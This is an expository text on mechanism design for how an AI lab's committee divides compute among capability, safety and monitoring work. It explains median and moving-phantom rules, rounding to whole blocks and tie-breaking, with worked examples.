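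Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013), in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized median rules*, add that under the mean and similar rules, voters will reach the equilibrium if they keep revising their ballots one at a time, each choosing the best reply to the others. On the committee, the member who wants 8 might first report 16, which raises the mean from 6.4 to 8. The three members who want less then drop to 0 one after another, and the mean falls to 7.6, 7.2 and 6.4. The member who wants 8 then goes up to 20, which raises the mean to 7.2, and the member who wants 16 does the same, which returns it to 8 and leaves nobody wanting to change their ballot.

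Both the mean and uniform phantoms can give safety 8 blocks, but the mean does so much less reliably. Renault and Trannoy assume that everyone knows everyone else's ideal, whereas a real committee votes once or twice, and some members will be more calculating than others. The mean gives safety 9.6 blocks if only the two members who want the most safety work exaggerate, and 4.8 if only the other three do. Uniform phantoms give 8 from honest ballots, and the lab also learns from those ballots what its staff want.

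The mean does have the advantage of a unique equilibrium outcome, while truthful median rules have extra equilibria, some of them bad. If all five members report 10 under uniform phantoms, the result is 10, and no member can change it alone, even if all of them want 2. The plain median has even more of these equilibria, because no member can change the result alone whenever all five report the same number. Yamamura points to experiments in which many people did not vote truthfully under truthful rules, and suggests that a rule like the mean could be a good alternative where bad equilibria are a serious problem. Two dishonest ballots can create a bad equilibrium. Under the plain median, if one member who wants 2 and the member who wants 4 both report 8, the ballots are 2, 8, 8, 8 and 16. Safety gets 8 blocks instead of 4, and no member can do better by changing a ballot alone. This still seems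 a minor risk for a lab, because an honest ballot could never have left either of those two members worse off.

### Whole blocks

Dividing compute between two uses in whole blocks causes little trouble. The median of a list with an odd number of entries is always one of those entries, so if every ballot and every phantom is a whole number of blocks, the outcome is too. The characterisation by Jennings and colleagues covers scales with a limited number of steps, such as grades from "Great" to "Terrible", so it also covers whole blocks.

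Uniform phantoms fall on whole numbers when the number of members divides the number of blocks, as with five members and 20 blocks. With seven members, they would be at 0, 2.86, 5.71, 8.57, 11.43, 14.29, 17.14 and 20. The lab can round these to 0, 3, 6, 9, 11, 14, 17 and 20. The rule stays truthful, since it is truthful wherever the phantoms are placed, but it becomes only approximately proportional. If two of the seven members want all 20 blocks to go to safety and the other five want none to, safety gets 6 blocks instead of 5.71.

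Rounding can also force the lab to favour one use slightly. With four members and 21 blocks, the middle phantom would be at 10.5, so it has to move to 10 or 11. If two members then vote for all safety and two for all capability, one use gets 11 blocks and the other gets 10. No rule that allocates whole blocks can avoid this while treating all voters alike and both uses alike. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues give the smallest case, in which there is only one block and two voters want it for different uses.

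Members may want to vote for fractions, such as 7.5 blocks. The lab can round each ballot to the nearest whole number before taking the median. A member who wants 7.3 blocks likes 7 best, then 8, then 6, so their preferences over whole numbers still have a single peak and they can't gain by misreporting them. Rounding the final median instead gives the same answer if the phantoms are whole numbers, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers.

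### What the choice of phantoms decides

A committee that adopts a median rule still has to choose the phantoms, which determine how far a minority can move the result. If k members all report at least αₖ blocks, safety gets at least αₖ, whatever the others report. If the other members all report αₖ or less, safety gets at most αₖ. The table shows the phantoms for three rules, including an invented compromise.

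| Members who want everything for safety (the rest want nothing for it) | Plain median | Compromise | Uniform phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Result for the running example | 4 | 6 | 8 |

All three rules are truthful, Pareto optimal and neutral. Under the plain median, any three members can direct the whole budget to their side. Under uniform phantoms, three members can secure only 12 blocks for safety, and two can secure 8. A lab could raise the lowest phantom above zero to guarantee safety a minimum share.

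The plain median is best for keeping the total ℓ1 distance small. Jennings and colleagues find that uniform phantoms are the best truthful rule on average if ideals are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the whole budget and dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, which gives large disappointments more weight.

That last condition is doubtful for safety compute. Anthropic's estimate for one week was about 6% of its research and development compute, and staff may well disagree about whether the right figure is 5% or 15%. Suppose the five members want 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 blocks. The uniform phantoms are still at 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, so the sixth number on the list is 3, the highest ballot. One member in five can secure up to a fifth of the budget, and nobody here wants more than that, so the member who wants the most safety work decides the result. Similarly, if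 nobody among 100 staff wants safety to have more than 15%, at most 15 of them can want more than the rule provides.

Some people would defend this as protection for a minority with strong views about safety, but a committee should know about it before it votes. The plain median would give safety 1 block. Phantoms at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 would give it 2, because they spread the minority's power over the range in which the members disagree. This rule is still truthful and Pareto optimal, but it is no longer neutral between the uses. If four members wanted all the compute to go to safety, safety would get 4 blocks.

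The lab also has to fix the phantoms before anyone sees the ballots. Someone who already knew that the members wanted 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 could make any number from 2 to 16 the result by putting four phantoms at that number and leaving the other two at 0 and 20.

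## Moving-phantom mechanisms for three or more uses

A lab could put monitoring on the ballot as a separate use, which would settle in advance whether the compute for monitoring comes out of the safety share or the capability share. The committee would then have to divide the budget among three uses. If it takes a separate median for each use, the medians may add up to more or less compute than the lab has.

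### Why separate medians fail

Suppose a smaller committee of three members has 6 blocks to divide, and each ballot lists capability, safety and monitoring in that order. If every member wants the whole budget for a different use, the ballots are (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6). The median is 0 for every use, so the lab allocates nothing. If the ballots are (3, 3, 0), (3, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3), the median is 3 for every use, which adds up to 9 blocks when the lab has only 6. With two uses and an odd number of voters, the medians always add up to the budget, because whoever casts the median ballot for safety also casts the median ballot for capability.

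Economists had long studied medians in several dimensions, but Freeman and colleagues point out that the earlier methods treat each dimension independently, so they don't help when the amounts must add up to a fixed total.

Fixed phantoms don't solve the problem either. With three or more uses, uniform phantoms produce medians that add up to at least the whole budget, as *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* notes, and often to more. They can't add up to less because the fraction of voters who want more for a use is at most the fraction of the budget it receives. If the uses together received less than the whole budget, those fractions of voters would add up to less than one, so at least one voter would not want more for any use. But every voter's ballot spends the whole budget, so every voter would want more for at least one use.

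The lab could scale the medians up or down until they add up to the total budget, but this rule is not truthful. Suppose the ballots are (0, 0, 6), (2, 4, 0) and (4, 2, 0). The medians are 2, 2 and 0, which scale up to (3, 3, 0). If the member who wants (4, 2, 0) reports (5, 1, 0) instead, the medians become 2, 1 and 0, and doubling them gives that member's preferred split of (4, 2, 0). Puppe and Rollmann also tested a rule of this kind in their Karlsruhe experiment, and participants were often honest under it.

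### The definition

Freeman and colleagues solved the problem by letting the phantoms move. The lab chooses a path for each phantom before the vote, and the ballots determine how far the phantoms move along their paths.

For n voters there are n + 1 phantoms, f₀(t) to fₙ(t). Each is a continuous function of a number t, called time, which runs from 0 to 1. The paths must meet four conditions:

- Every phantom starts at zero, so fₖ(0) = 0.
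- No phantom ever moves down.
- The phantoms keep their order, with f₀ the highest and fₙ the lowest.
- By the end, each phantom is at least as high as the matching uniform phantom, so fₖ(1) ≥ b(n − k)/n.

Write qᵢⱼ for the number of blocks that voter i's ballot gives to use j. Use j then receives

aⱼ = med(q₁ⱼ, …, qₙⱼ, f₀(t\*), …, fₙ(t\*)),

where t\* is a time at which a₁ + … + aₘ = b. The original definition had every phantom finish at b, but Cembrano and colleagues observe that the weaker fourth condition is enough.

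The procedure has four steps:

1. Put all the phantoms at zero. Each use then has n + 1 zeros and only n ballots on its list, so every median is zero.
2. Raise the phantoms along their paths. They have the same positions for every use.
3. At each moment, take the median for each use.
4. Stop when the medians add up to b. These medians are the split.

At least one value of t always gives a total of b. The total starts at zero and changes continuously, and by t = 1 it is at least b because the phantoms are then no lower than uniform phantoms. Several values of t may give a total of b, but they all give the same split, because no median falls as the phantoms rise, and so the total can stay the same only if every median does. Since the total never falls as t increases, a program can find a suitable t by trying t = 0.5, checking whether the total is too high or too low, and repeatedly halving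 the range.

### The independent markets rule

In the independent markets rule, the phantoms stay evenly spaced and the gaps between them widen:

fₖ(t) = min(b(n − k)t, b).

Suppose the three members' ballots are (6, 0, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 2). With three ballots and four phantoms, each median is the fourth smallest of seven numbers. The table shows the phantoms as they rise.

| Phantom positions | Capability | Safety | Monitoring | Total |
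|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0.67, 1.33, 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0, 1.33, 2.67, 4 | 2.67 | 2 | 1.33 | 6 |

In the last row, the list for capability is 0, 1.33, 2, **2.67**, 4, 4, 6. For safety it is 0, 0, 1.33, **2**, 2, 2.67, 4, and for monitoring it is 0, 0, 0, **1.33**, 2, 2.67, 4. The medians add up to 6, so the phantoms stop and the result is (2.67, 2, 1.33). If the phantoms had continued to the uniform positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, the medians would have been 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 8 blocks.

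The even spacing gives blocs of one-use voters their proportional share. If two of the three members want everything for capability and the third wants everything for safety, the capability median sits on the second phantom above zero and the safety median on the first. Capability therefore always has twice as much as safety, and the phantoms stop when the allocation is (4, 2, 0). With only two uses, the rule gives the same result as uniform phantoms.

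### Phantoms as prices

The rule gets its name from Freeman and colleagues, who proved that its result can be read as a set of market prices. In this reading, each use has its own market, and every market sells the same quantity of some divisible good. Each member has $1 to spend in each market and cannot move money between markets. A member who wants 4 blocks for capability values one unit in the capability market at $4, and buys only if the price is at most $4.

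If half a unit is on sale in each market, supply equals demand at prices of $4 for capability, $2 for safety and $2 for monitoring. These add up to $8, which exceeds the budget of 6. Putting more on sale lowers the total. At three quarters of a unit, the prices are $2.67, $2 and $1.33, which add up to $6 and match the split.

The phantoms are the prices that would result if a whole number of members spent their full dollar. In the capability market, the members who want 6 and 4 blocks each spend their full $1 and together buy three quarters of a unit, so the price is 2/0.75 = $2.67. In the monitoring market, only one member buys, so the price is 1/0.75 = $1.33. In the safety market, the price is $2, which is exactly what two members think a unit is worth. They are therefore indifferent about buying more, and together they spend $1.50.

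Freeman and colleagues also describe a voting game in which each member has one credit for each use and may spend any part of it. The lab divides the budget in proportion to the credits spent. When members act strategically, the only equilibrium outcome is the split from the independent markets rule. In the example, members spend 2 credits on capability, 1.5 on safety and 1 on monitoring, and dividing 6 blocks in those proportions again gives (2.67, 2, 1.33). Similarly, with two uses, strategic voting under the mean leads to the same result as uniform phantoms.

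### The utilitarian rule

Under the utilitarian rule, the phantoms move from zero to the whole budget, b, one at a time. Phantom fₖ stays at zero until t = k/n, then rises steadily and reaches b at t = (k + 1)/n. The lowest phantom, fₙ, stays at zero throughout.

With the same three ballots, f₀ moves first. By the time it reaches 6, each median has risen to the lowest ballot for its use, which gives 2, 0 and 0. Then f₁ moves, and by the time it reaches 4, the medians have risen to the second-lowest ballots, which are 4, 2 and 0. The total is now 6, so the phantoms stop at 6, 4, 0 and 0, and the result is (4, 2, 0). The result would be the same if f₁ continued to 6.

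Moving the phantoms in this order keeps the total ℓ1 distance as small as possible because it funds the most widely supported blocks first. All three members want at least 2 blocks for capability, so the rule funds those while f₀ is moving. Two members want another 2 blocks for capability, and two want 2 blocks for safety, so the rule funds these next, which uses up the budget. Only one member wants compute for monitoring, and only one wants a fifth or sixth block for capability. Any other split would replace a block that at least two members want with one that at most one member wants.

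Sometimes several splits have the same smallest total distance. If one of two members votes (6, 0, 0) and the other (0, 6, 0), every way of dividing the 6 blocks between capability and safety ties. The phantoms produce (3, 3, 0), and in general they produce the tied split closest to equal shares. Goel and colleagues had instead broken ties by a fixed order of the uses, which gives the first use listed an advantage. With two uses and an odd number of voters, the utilitarian rule is the plain median.

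### Other paths

A lab can choose other paths for the phantoms, and each choice gives a different truthful rule. In the Ladder mechanism, as Cembrano and colleagues describe it, all the phantoms move at the same speed, but each starts only after the one above it has risen by b/n. In GreedyMax, all the phantoms but the last rise together. The table shows each rule's result for the ballots (6, 0, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 2).

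| Rule | Phantoms when they stop | Capability | Safety | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6, 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ladder | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Independent markets | 4, 2.67, 1.33, 0 | 2.67 | 2 | 1.33 |
| GreedyMax | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean (not truthful) | none | 4 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The choice of path determines how many members must want a use before the lab gives it compute. Only one of the three members wants any compute for monitoring. The utilitarian rule gives monitoring none, while GreedyMax gives it the full amount that member asked for. GreedyMax depends only on the highest ballot for each use, so the other two members' support for capability doesn't affect the result.

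Moving phantoms can stop at fractions of a block, as they do here under the independent markets rule. A lab that allocates only whole blocks therefore needs the version with stepwise phantoms that Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues define.

### Why no lie helps

With two uses, the median was truthful because the phantoms stayed fixed however members voted. With three or more, the ballots affect where the phantoms stop, but Freeman and colleagues prove that members still can't gain by lying, for any set of paths that meets the conditions. Their proof splits the effect of a lie into two steps.

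Suppose a member's ideal split is p and an honest ballot produces the result a. The member instead submits a false ballot, while everyone else's ballots stay the same.

With the phantoms held still, the false ballot can only leave each median where it is or move it away from the member's ideal, by the same argument as with two uses. If these movements sum to y, the ℓ1 distance from p grows from d(p, a) to d(p, a) + y.

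**The phantoms then move to correct the sum.** The medians added up to b before the lie and have moved by y in total, so their sum is off by at most y. The phantoms rise if the sum is too small and fall if it is too large. All the medians that move now go in the same direction, so together they move by exactly the amount by which the sum was off, which is at most y. Even if all of this movement is towards the member's ideal, the distance shrinks by at most y. It therefore ends no smaller than d(p, a), the distance with an honest ballot.

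Suppose the member who wants (2, 2, 2) tries to get more for monitoring by reporting (0, 0, 6) under the independent markets rule.

| | Capability | Safety | Monitoring | Total | Distance from (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballot | 2.67 | 2 | 1.33 | 6 | 1.33 |
| False ballot, phantoms held still | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 2 |
| False ballot, after the phantoms rise | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 2 |

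The false ballot first lowers safety by 0.67 blocks, so y = 0.67. The phantoms then rise to 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5, which allocates the missing 0.67 blocks. Half goes to capability, which already had more than the member wanted, and half goes to safety and monitoring. These gains and losses cancel out, leaving the member at a distance of 2 instead of 1.33. Under the mean, the same lie would have helped the member by reducing the distance from 4 to 2.67.

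The lie did raise monitoring from 1.33 blocks to 1.5. This is why the proof needs ℓ1 distance, in which a block gained for one use offsets exactly one block lost elsewhere. If the member minded a missing block of monitoring more than five times as much as any other misplaced block, they would gain from casting the false ballot. Moving phantoms are therefore not truthful for single-peaked preferences in general, unlike the medians for two uses, as *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* notes.

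The proof still holds if the phantoms have different positions for different uses. A lab willing to give up neutrality could therefore guarantee safety a minimum here too, for example by starting all the safety phantoms at 1 block instead of zero.

### Truthful rules outside the class

With two uses, moving-phantom mechanisms are the only truthful, anonymous, neutral and continuous rules. Whether this also holds for three or more uses was an open question for several years. In 2024, Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin still called moving phantoms "essentially the only known truthful mechanisms" for this problem.

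*Truthful Budget Aggregation* settled the question that year by constructing other rules with all four properties. The simplest modifies GreedyMax by capping each use at a level the lab picks, which must be at least half the budget. If GreedyMax gives a use more than the cap, the lab cuts it to the cap and shares the excess equally among the other uses. Suppose the cap is 4 of the 6 blocks and the ballots are (6, 0, 0), (6, 0, 0) and (5, 1, 0). GreedyMax gives (5, 1, 0). The lab then moves 1 block from capability, half to safety and half to monitoring, which gives (4, 1.5, 0.5).

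No moving-phantom mechanism could produce that split. Every ballot gives monitoring zero, so a median of 0.5 would require a phantom at 0.5. That phantom would also be on the list for safety, along with ballots of 0, 0 and 1. Four of the seven numbers would be 1 or less, so the median could not be 1.5.

The capped rule is truthful. The cap changes the result only when GreedyMax would give a use more than the cap. This happens only if every ballot does so too, and if the highest ballots for the other uses add up to less than the cap leaves over. Every member then wants more for the capped use, and less for each of the others, than the capped rule gives. The only improvement would be to push the use above its cap, which no ballot can do. A member also gains nothing from a lie that triggers the cap, because they could have got the same result by lying under GreedyMax, which is truthful.

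The same property makes these rules unattractive for a vote. If all three members want (6, 0, 0), the rule overrides them and returns (4, 1, 1). Its ceiling applies to every use, including safety, though a lab might want one only on capability compute. De Berg and colleagues found a rule outside the class that respects unanimous ballots, but they prove it truthful only for two voters and three uses, by a long case analysis. Cembrano and colleagues mention another truthful rule for the same small case, by Bei and colleagues (2026), but that rule does not treat the uses alike.

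De Berg and colleagues show that rules outside the moving-phantom class get no closer to the mean in the worst case, though researchers had hoped they might. Suppose two of three members want (2, 2, 2) and the third wants (6, 0, 0), with everything going to capability work. The mean is (3.33, 1.33, 1.33), but every truthful, anonymous, neutral and continuous rule must return (2, 2, 2), so the third member has no influence on the result.

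Nobody has yet described all the truthful rules for three or more uses. De Berg and colleagues leave the problem open and say that, given their capped rules, they have no natural conjecture about the answer. Cembrano and colleagues, who cite a 2026 version of that paper, add that none of its new rules is single-minded proportional. A lab that wants a truthful, single-minded proportional rule that treats all uses alike can therefore choose only among moving-phantom mechanisms at present.

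## Dividing compute in whole blocks

Some compute comes in units that a lab cannot split for large jobs. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, the documentation for one of Google's AI chips, any group of 64 or more of these chips consists of one or more "cubes" of 64, and a full pod has 144 cubes. A lab that divided a pod among teams with large jobs would have b = 144 blocks, and it couldn't give safety 12.4 of them. (Smaller jobs can run on part of a cube.)

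With two uses, whole blocks cause little trouble because the lab can round the median. With three or more, the rounding of one use depends on the others because the total must stay at b, and this can give members a reason to lie. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues study this problem in what they call the integral setting, where members vote for whole numbers of blocks and the rule returns whole numbers too. The restriction on votes matters as much as the one on outcomes, because almost no usable rule is truthful if members may vote for fractions.

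### Why rounding the result fails

The simplest idea is to run the independent markets rule and round the result. Methods for this already exist because governments have to divide whole parliamentary seats among states or parties. One such method, the quota method, hands out blocks one at a time. At each step, it rules out any use that already has its full share of the blocks distributed so far, counting the current one. It gives the block to the remaining use with the highest score, which is the use's unrounded amount divided by one more than the number of blocks it already has.

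Suppose four members divide 4 blocks among five uses: capability, monitoring, tests for dangerous abilities, misuse classifiers, and interpretability (research on what goes on inside a model). Each member wants 3 blocks for capability and 1 for safety work, but each chooses a different kind of safety work. The member who chooses monitoring, for example, votes (3, 1, 0, 0, 0). The independent markets rule gives capability 2 blocks and every other use half a block.

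The quota method gives capability the first and third blocks. Capability can't have the second or fourth because it already has its full share, which is 1 of the first two blocks and 2 of the first four. The four safety uses tie for the second and fourth blocks. If ties go to the use listed first, monitoring and testing get one each, and the result is (2, 1, 1, 0, 0).

The member who wants interpretability now reports (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) instead of (3, 0, 0, 0, 1). The independent markets rule then gives capability 2.29 blocks, three of the safety uses 0.57 each, and interpretability nothing. Because capability's share is now above 2, it can receive a third block, and the quota method returns (3, 1, 0, 0, 0).

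| | Result | Distance from (3, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest ballot, before rounding | (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 3 |
| False ballot, before rounding | (2.29, 0.57, 0.57, 0.57, 0) | 3.43 |
| Honest ballot, after rounding | (2, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| False ballot, after rounding | (3, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |

Before rounding, the lie hurts the member, as it must under a truthful rule, but after rounding it helps. Rounding removes the half block that the honest ballot wins for interpretability, so the member loses nothing by giving it up. The extra 0.29 blocks that the lie wins for capability are enough to bring it a whole block. Breaking the ties differently would only change which members can gain by lying, because two of the four safety uses always end up with nothing.

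Hamilton's method fails in a similar way. As the U.S. Census Bureau describes it for seats in the House of Representatives, each state keeps the whole number in its share, and the leftover seats go to the states with the largest fractions. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues give an example with ten members, six uses and 8 blocks. Five members want every block for capability, and each of the other five wants 7 for capability and 1 for a small use that only they support. The independent markets rule gives capability 5.33 blocks and each small use 0.53. The small uses have the larger fractions, so three of them get the three leftover blocks, and the result is (5, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), with capability listed first. If a member whose small use got nothing instead reports wanting all 8 blocks for capability, capability's share rises to 5.71 and has the largest fraction. The result becomes (6, 1, 1, 0,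 0, 0), which cuts the distance between the result and the division that member wants from 6 to 4.

Divisor methods multiply all the amounts by a common number and round them at a set threshold, choosing the number so that the results add up to the right total. H. Peyton Young notes that these are the only methods that avoid two paradoxes of apportionment, including the Alabama paradox, in which a state loses a seat because the parliament grows. But they don't preserve truthfulness either. Jefferson's method, for example, always rounds down. If four members dividing 2 blocks vote (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0), the independent markets rule returns (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Jefferson's method gives the first block to the first use, and the first two uses tie for the second block. If the tie goes to the use with the larger amount, the result is (2, 0, 0, 0). A member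 who wants (1, 1, 0, 0) can instead report (0, 2, 0, 0), which changes the unrounded amounts to (0.86, 0.57, 0.29, 0.29) and the result to (1, 1, 0, 0), as that member wants.

| Rounding method | How it rounds | Truthful with independent markets? |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | One block at a time, with a limit on each use | No |
| Hamilton | Down, then leftovers to the largest fractions | No |
| Jefferson | Scale, then round down | No, if ties favour the larger use |
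| Webster | Scale, then round to the nearest whole number | No, if ties favour the larger use |
| Adams | Scale, then round up | Not covered by the theorem |

The theorem also covers other divisor methods whose threshold lies at the same point between every two consecutive whole numbers, as long as they don't round every fraction up. Some of these fail no matter how ties are broken. The question remains open for Adams's method, which does round every fraction up, but that method would be of little help to this committee because it gives at least one block to every use with any support, which is impossible when five uses share 4 blocks.

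### Phantoms that move one block at a time

Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues solve the problem by building the rounding into the phantoms. In an integral moving-phantom mechanism, each use has its own n + 1 phantoms. Write φₖⱼ(τ) for the position of phantom k on use j after τ steps. The lab chooses these positions before the vote, subject to four conditions:

- Every phantom starts at zero and takes only whole-number positions.
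- No phantom ever moves down.
- In each step, at most one phantom on one use moves, and it moves by one block.
- By the last step, φₖⱼ is at least b(n − k)/n, rounded up.

As with divisible compute, each use receives the median of its ballots and phantoms at a step where these medians add up to b. With three members, three uses and 6 blocks, there are 12 phantoms, and the definition allows b × m × (n + 1) = 72 steps.

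Every ballot and every phantom is a whole number, so each median is too. Moving one phantom by one block changes one median by at most one block, so the total either stays the same or rises by 1, and it can't skip the budget b. If the phantoms moved on all uses at once, the total could jump past the budget. Suppose a lab has one block, and one member wants it for capability while another wants it for safety. If the deciding phantom reached 1 on both uses together, the total would go from 0 to 2, skipping the budget of 1.

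Every rule in this class is truthful. The two-step proof for divisible compute still works here because it needs the phantoms to follow fixed paths that never go down. Those paths don't have to be smooth or the same for every use. Other truthful whole-block rules may exist. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues leave a full description of them to future work and suggest that it may be easier to find than the one for divisible compute.

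### FloorIM and the committee of three

A lab can make whole-block phantoms from ordinary moving phantoms by rounding their positions. FloorIM does this for the independent markets rule. The evenly spaced phantoms rise as usual, and whenever one reaches a new whole number, the matching whole-block phantom moves up by one block on each use in turn. If several reach whole numbers at once, the higher ones move first. FloorIM also stops phantom k permanently at b(n − k)/n, rounded up.

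The committee of three is dividing 6 blocks among capability, safety and monitoring, in that order. Its members' ballots are (6, 0, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 2). The final positions of the four phantoms are 6, 4, 2 and 0, and the table shows what happens as they rise.

| Phantom positions | Capability | Safety | Monitoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
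| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 4, 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 (capability only) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

In the last row, the list for capability is 0, 1, 2, **3**, 4, 4, 6. The total has reached 6, so the phantoms stop and the committee gets (3, 2, 1). Every row between the first and the last takes three single moves, one for each use, so the procedure ends on the 22nd move.

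The independent markets rule gave (2.67, 2, 1.33) for the same ballots, so requiring whole blocks moves a third of a block from monitoring to capability. The member who wants (2, 2, 2) is now at a distance of 2 instead of 1.33, and each of the other two is 0.67 closer. Hamilton's method would also have rounded (2.67, 2, 1.33) to (3, 2, 1). FloorIM is valuable because members can't exploit it, even though its results often look the same as ordinary rounding.

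If the member who wants (2, 2, 2) exaggerates by reporting (0, 0, 6), FloorIM returns (4, 1, 1). Monitoring gets no extra blocks, and the distance between the result and what the member wants doubles from 2 to 4.

FloorIM also removes the opportunity to gain by lying in the committee with five uses. With honest ballots, capability's median reaches 3 before the median of any safety use reaches 1, and the last block goes to whichever safety use comes first. The result is (3, 1, 0, 0, 0), the same split that the liar got by lying under the quota method. Reporting (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) no longer changes the result. Three members are closer to what they want than under the quota method's honest result of (2, 1, 1, 0, 0), and the fourth is equally close.

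### FloorUtil

FloorUtil rounds the phantoms of the utilitarian rule in the same way. For the committee of three, it gives (4, 2, 0), the same division as the utilitarian rule, which was already in whole blocks.

FloorUtil always gives the same result as running the utilitarian rule and then rounding with Hamilton's method, with ties going to uses in a fixed order. This combination is the exception to the pattern of rounding failures. The utilitarian rule moves its phantoms one after another, so at most one phantom can be between whole numbers when they stop. Since the ballots are whole numbers, every use with a fractional amount must be level with that phantom, so all these uses have the same fraction. Members therefore can't exploit differences between fractions, and only the fixed order decides which uses get the leftover blocks. For example, if one member votes (5, 0, 0) and another (0,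 5, 0), the utilitarian rule returns (2.5, 2.5, 0). With capability first in the order, Hamilton's method rounds this to (3, 2, 0), which is also FloorUtil's result.

A committee can carry out FloorUtil without phantoms, using the counting method of Goel and colleagues. Every block of every use is a separate candidate. A member who wants 4 blocks for capability votes for its first, second, third and fourth blocks, and the b blocks with the most votes win. For the committee of three, the count is:

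| | First and second blocks | Third and fourth blocks | Fifth and sixth blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 votes each | 2 votes each | 1 vote each |
| Safety | 2 votes each | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 1 vote each | 0 | 0 |

Six blocks, four for capability and two for safety, have at least two votes each, so the committee funds them. To match FloorUtil when votes are tied, the committee funds lower-numbered blocks first and then follows the order of the uses.

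This version also has a short proof of truthfulness. If a member's ballot is false, replacing one block they don't want with one they do changes at most one block in the outcome. Any change either removes an unwanted block or adds a wanted one, so the member can't end up worse off. Repeating the swap eventually turns the false ballot into the honest one without hurting the member at any step.

### A truthful rule that wastes a block

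Some integral moving-phantom mechanisms give poor results. Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues illustrate their definition of these mechanisms with an example that has two voters, three uses and four blocks. The ballots are (4, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0), and the mechanism returns (2, 1, 1). The third use gets a quarter of the budget even though both voters gave it no blocks.

This can happen because the definition sets minimum final positions for the phantoms but doesn't stop them from rising further or too early. With two voters, the median is the third smallest of five numbers. Both ballots for the third use are zero, so its median can be 1 only if all three of its phantoms have reached at least 1. FloorIM and FloorUtil prevent this by keeping the lowest phantom at zero, since the n ballots and that phantom then make n + 1 zeros. For these ballots, FloorIM returns (3, 1, 0), which reduces the distance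 from one voter's ballot from 4 to 2 and from the other's from 2 to 0.

A lab can also use this freedom to guarantee safety work a minimum share, as it could if compute were divisible, but the rule may then override a unanimous vote.

### Which use gets the contested block

FloorIM and FloorUtil both need an order of uses, and any rule that allocates whole blocks must favour one use or one voter in some cases. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives a short proof for two voters who disagree about two alternatives. In terms of compute, suppose one member wants the only block for capability, the other wants it for safety, and the rule gives it to safety. If we swap the two uses on both ballots, a rule that treats uses alike must give the block to capability instead. But the swap has only exchanged the two members' ballots, so a rule that treats members alike must still give it to safety.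 No rule can therefore treat both uses and members alike in this case. If compute were divisible, each use would get half a block.

An odd number of members avoids this problem when there are two uses, but not always when there are three. If three members each want all 4 blocks to go to a different use, treating all members and all uses alike would mean giving each use 4/3 blocks, which is not a whole number.

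Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a more general result that covers sports leagues and chess tournaments as well as votes. If nothing in the record distinguishes two contestants, a rule that must rank one above the other needs outside information, such as a coin flip, an alphabetical convention or a seeding from before the contest. For a lab, the natural choice is a published order of uses. The lab has to settle this order before anyone votes, because otherwise whoever sets it can look at the ballots first and choose which use gets the contested block.

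In rules made by rounding phantoms down, such as FloorIM and FloorUtil, changing the order can change each use's amount by at most one block. If a large lab divides its compute into only 20 blocks, each block is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and smaller blocks reduce the stakes. The lab could also rotate the order between votes or choose it at random. A random order doesn't give members a reason to lie, because these rules are truthful for every order. Letting the chair's ballot settle ties is riskier, since the proof of truthfulness assumes that no ballot affects the phantoms' paths.

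The tie-breaking order can also help members who coordinate, as an example from Goel and colleagues shows. Truthfulness only protects a vote against one member lying at a time. Suppose four members are dividing 2 blocks. Two want both blocks for capability, one wants a block each for monitoring and testing, and one wants a block each for classifiers and interpretability. If everyone votes honestly, capability gets both blocks. If the two safety supporters agree to vote for monitoring and classifiers, four blocks tie with two votes each. With capability last in the order, monitoring and classifiers win, and each safety supporter gets one block they wanted instead of none. With capability first, FloorUtil gives one block to capability and one to monitoring, so only one safety supporter gains.

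A lab that doesn't want any fixed order could round at random. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) gives a procedure that rounds each share up or down, keeps the total unchanged, and gives each group its exact share on average. In the committee with five uses, capability would get its 2 blocks, and two of the four safety uses, drawn at random, would get one block each.

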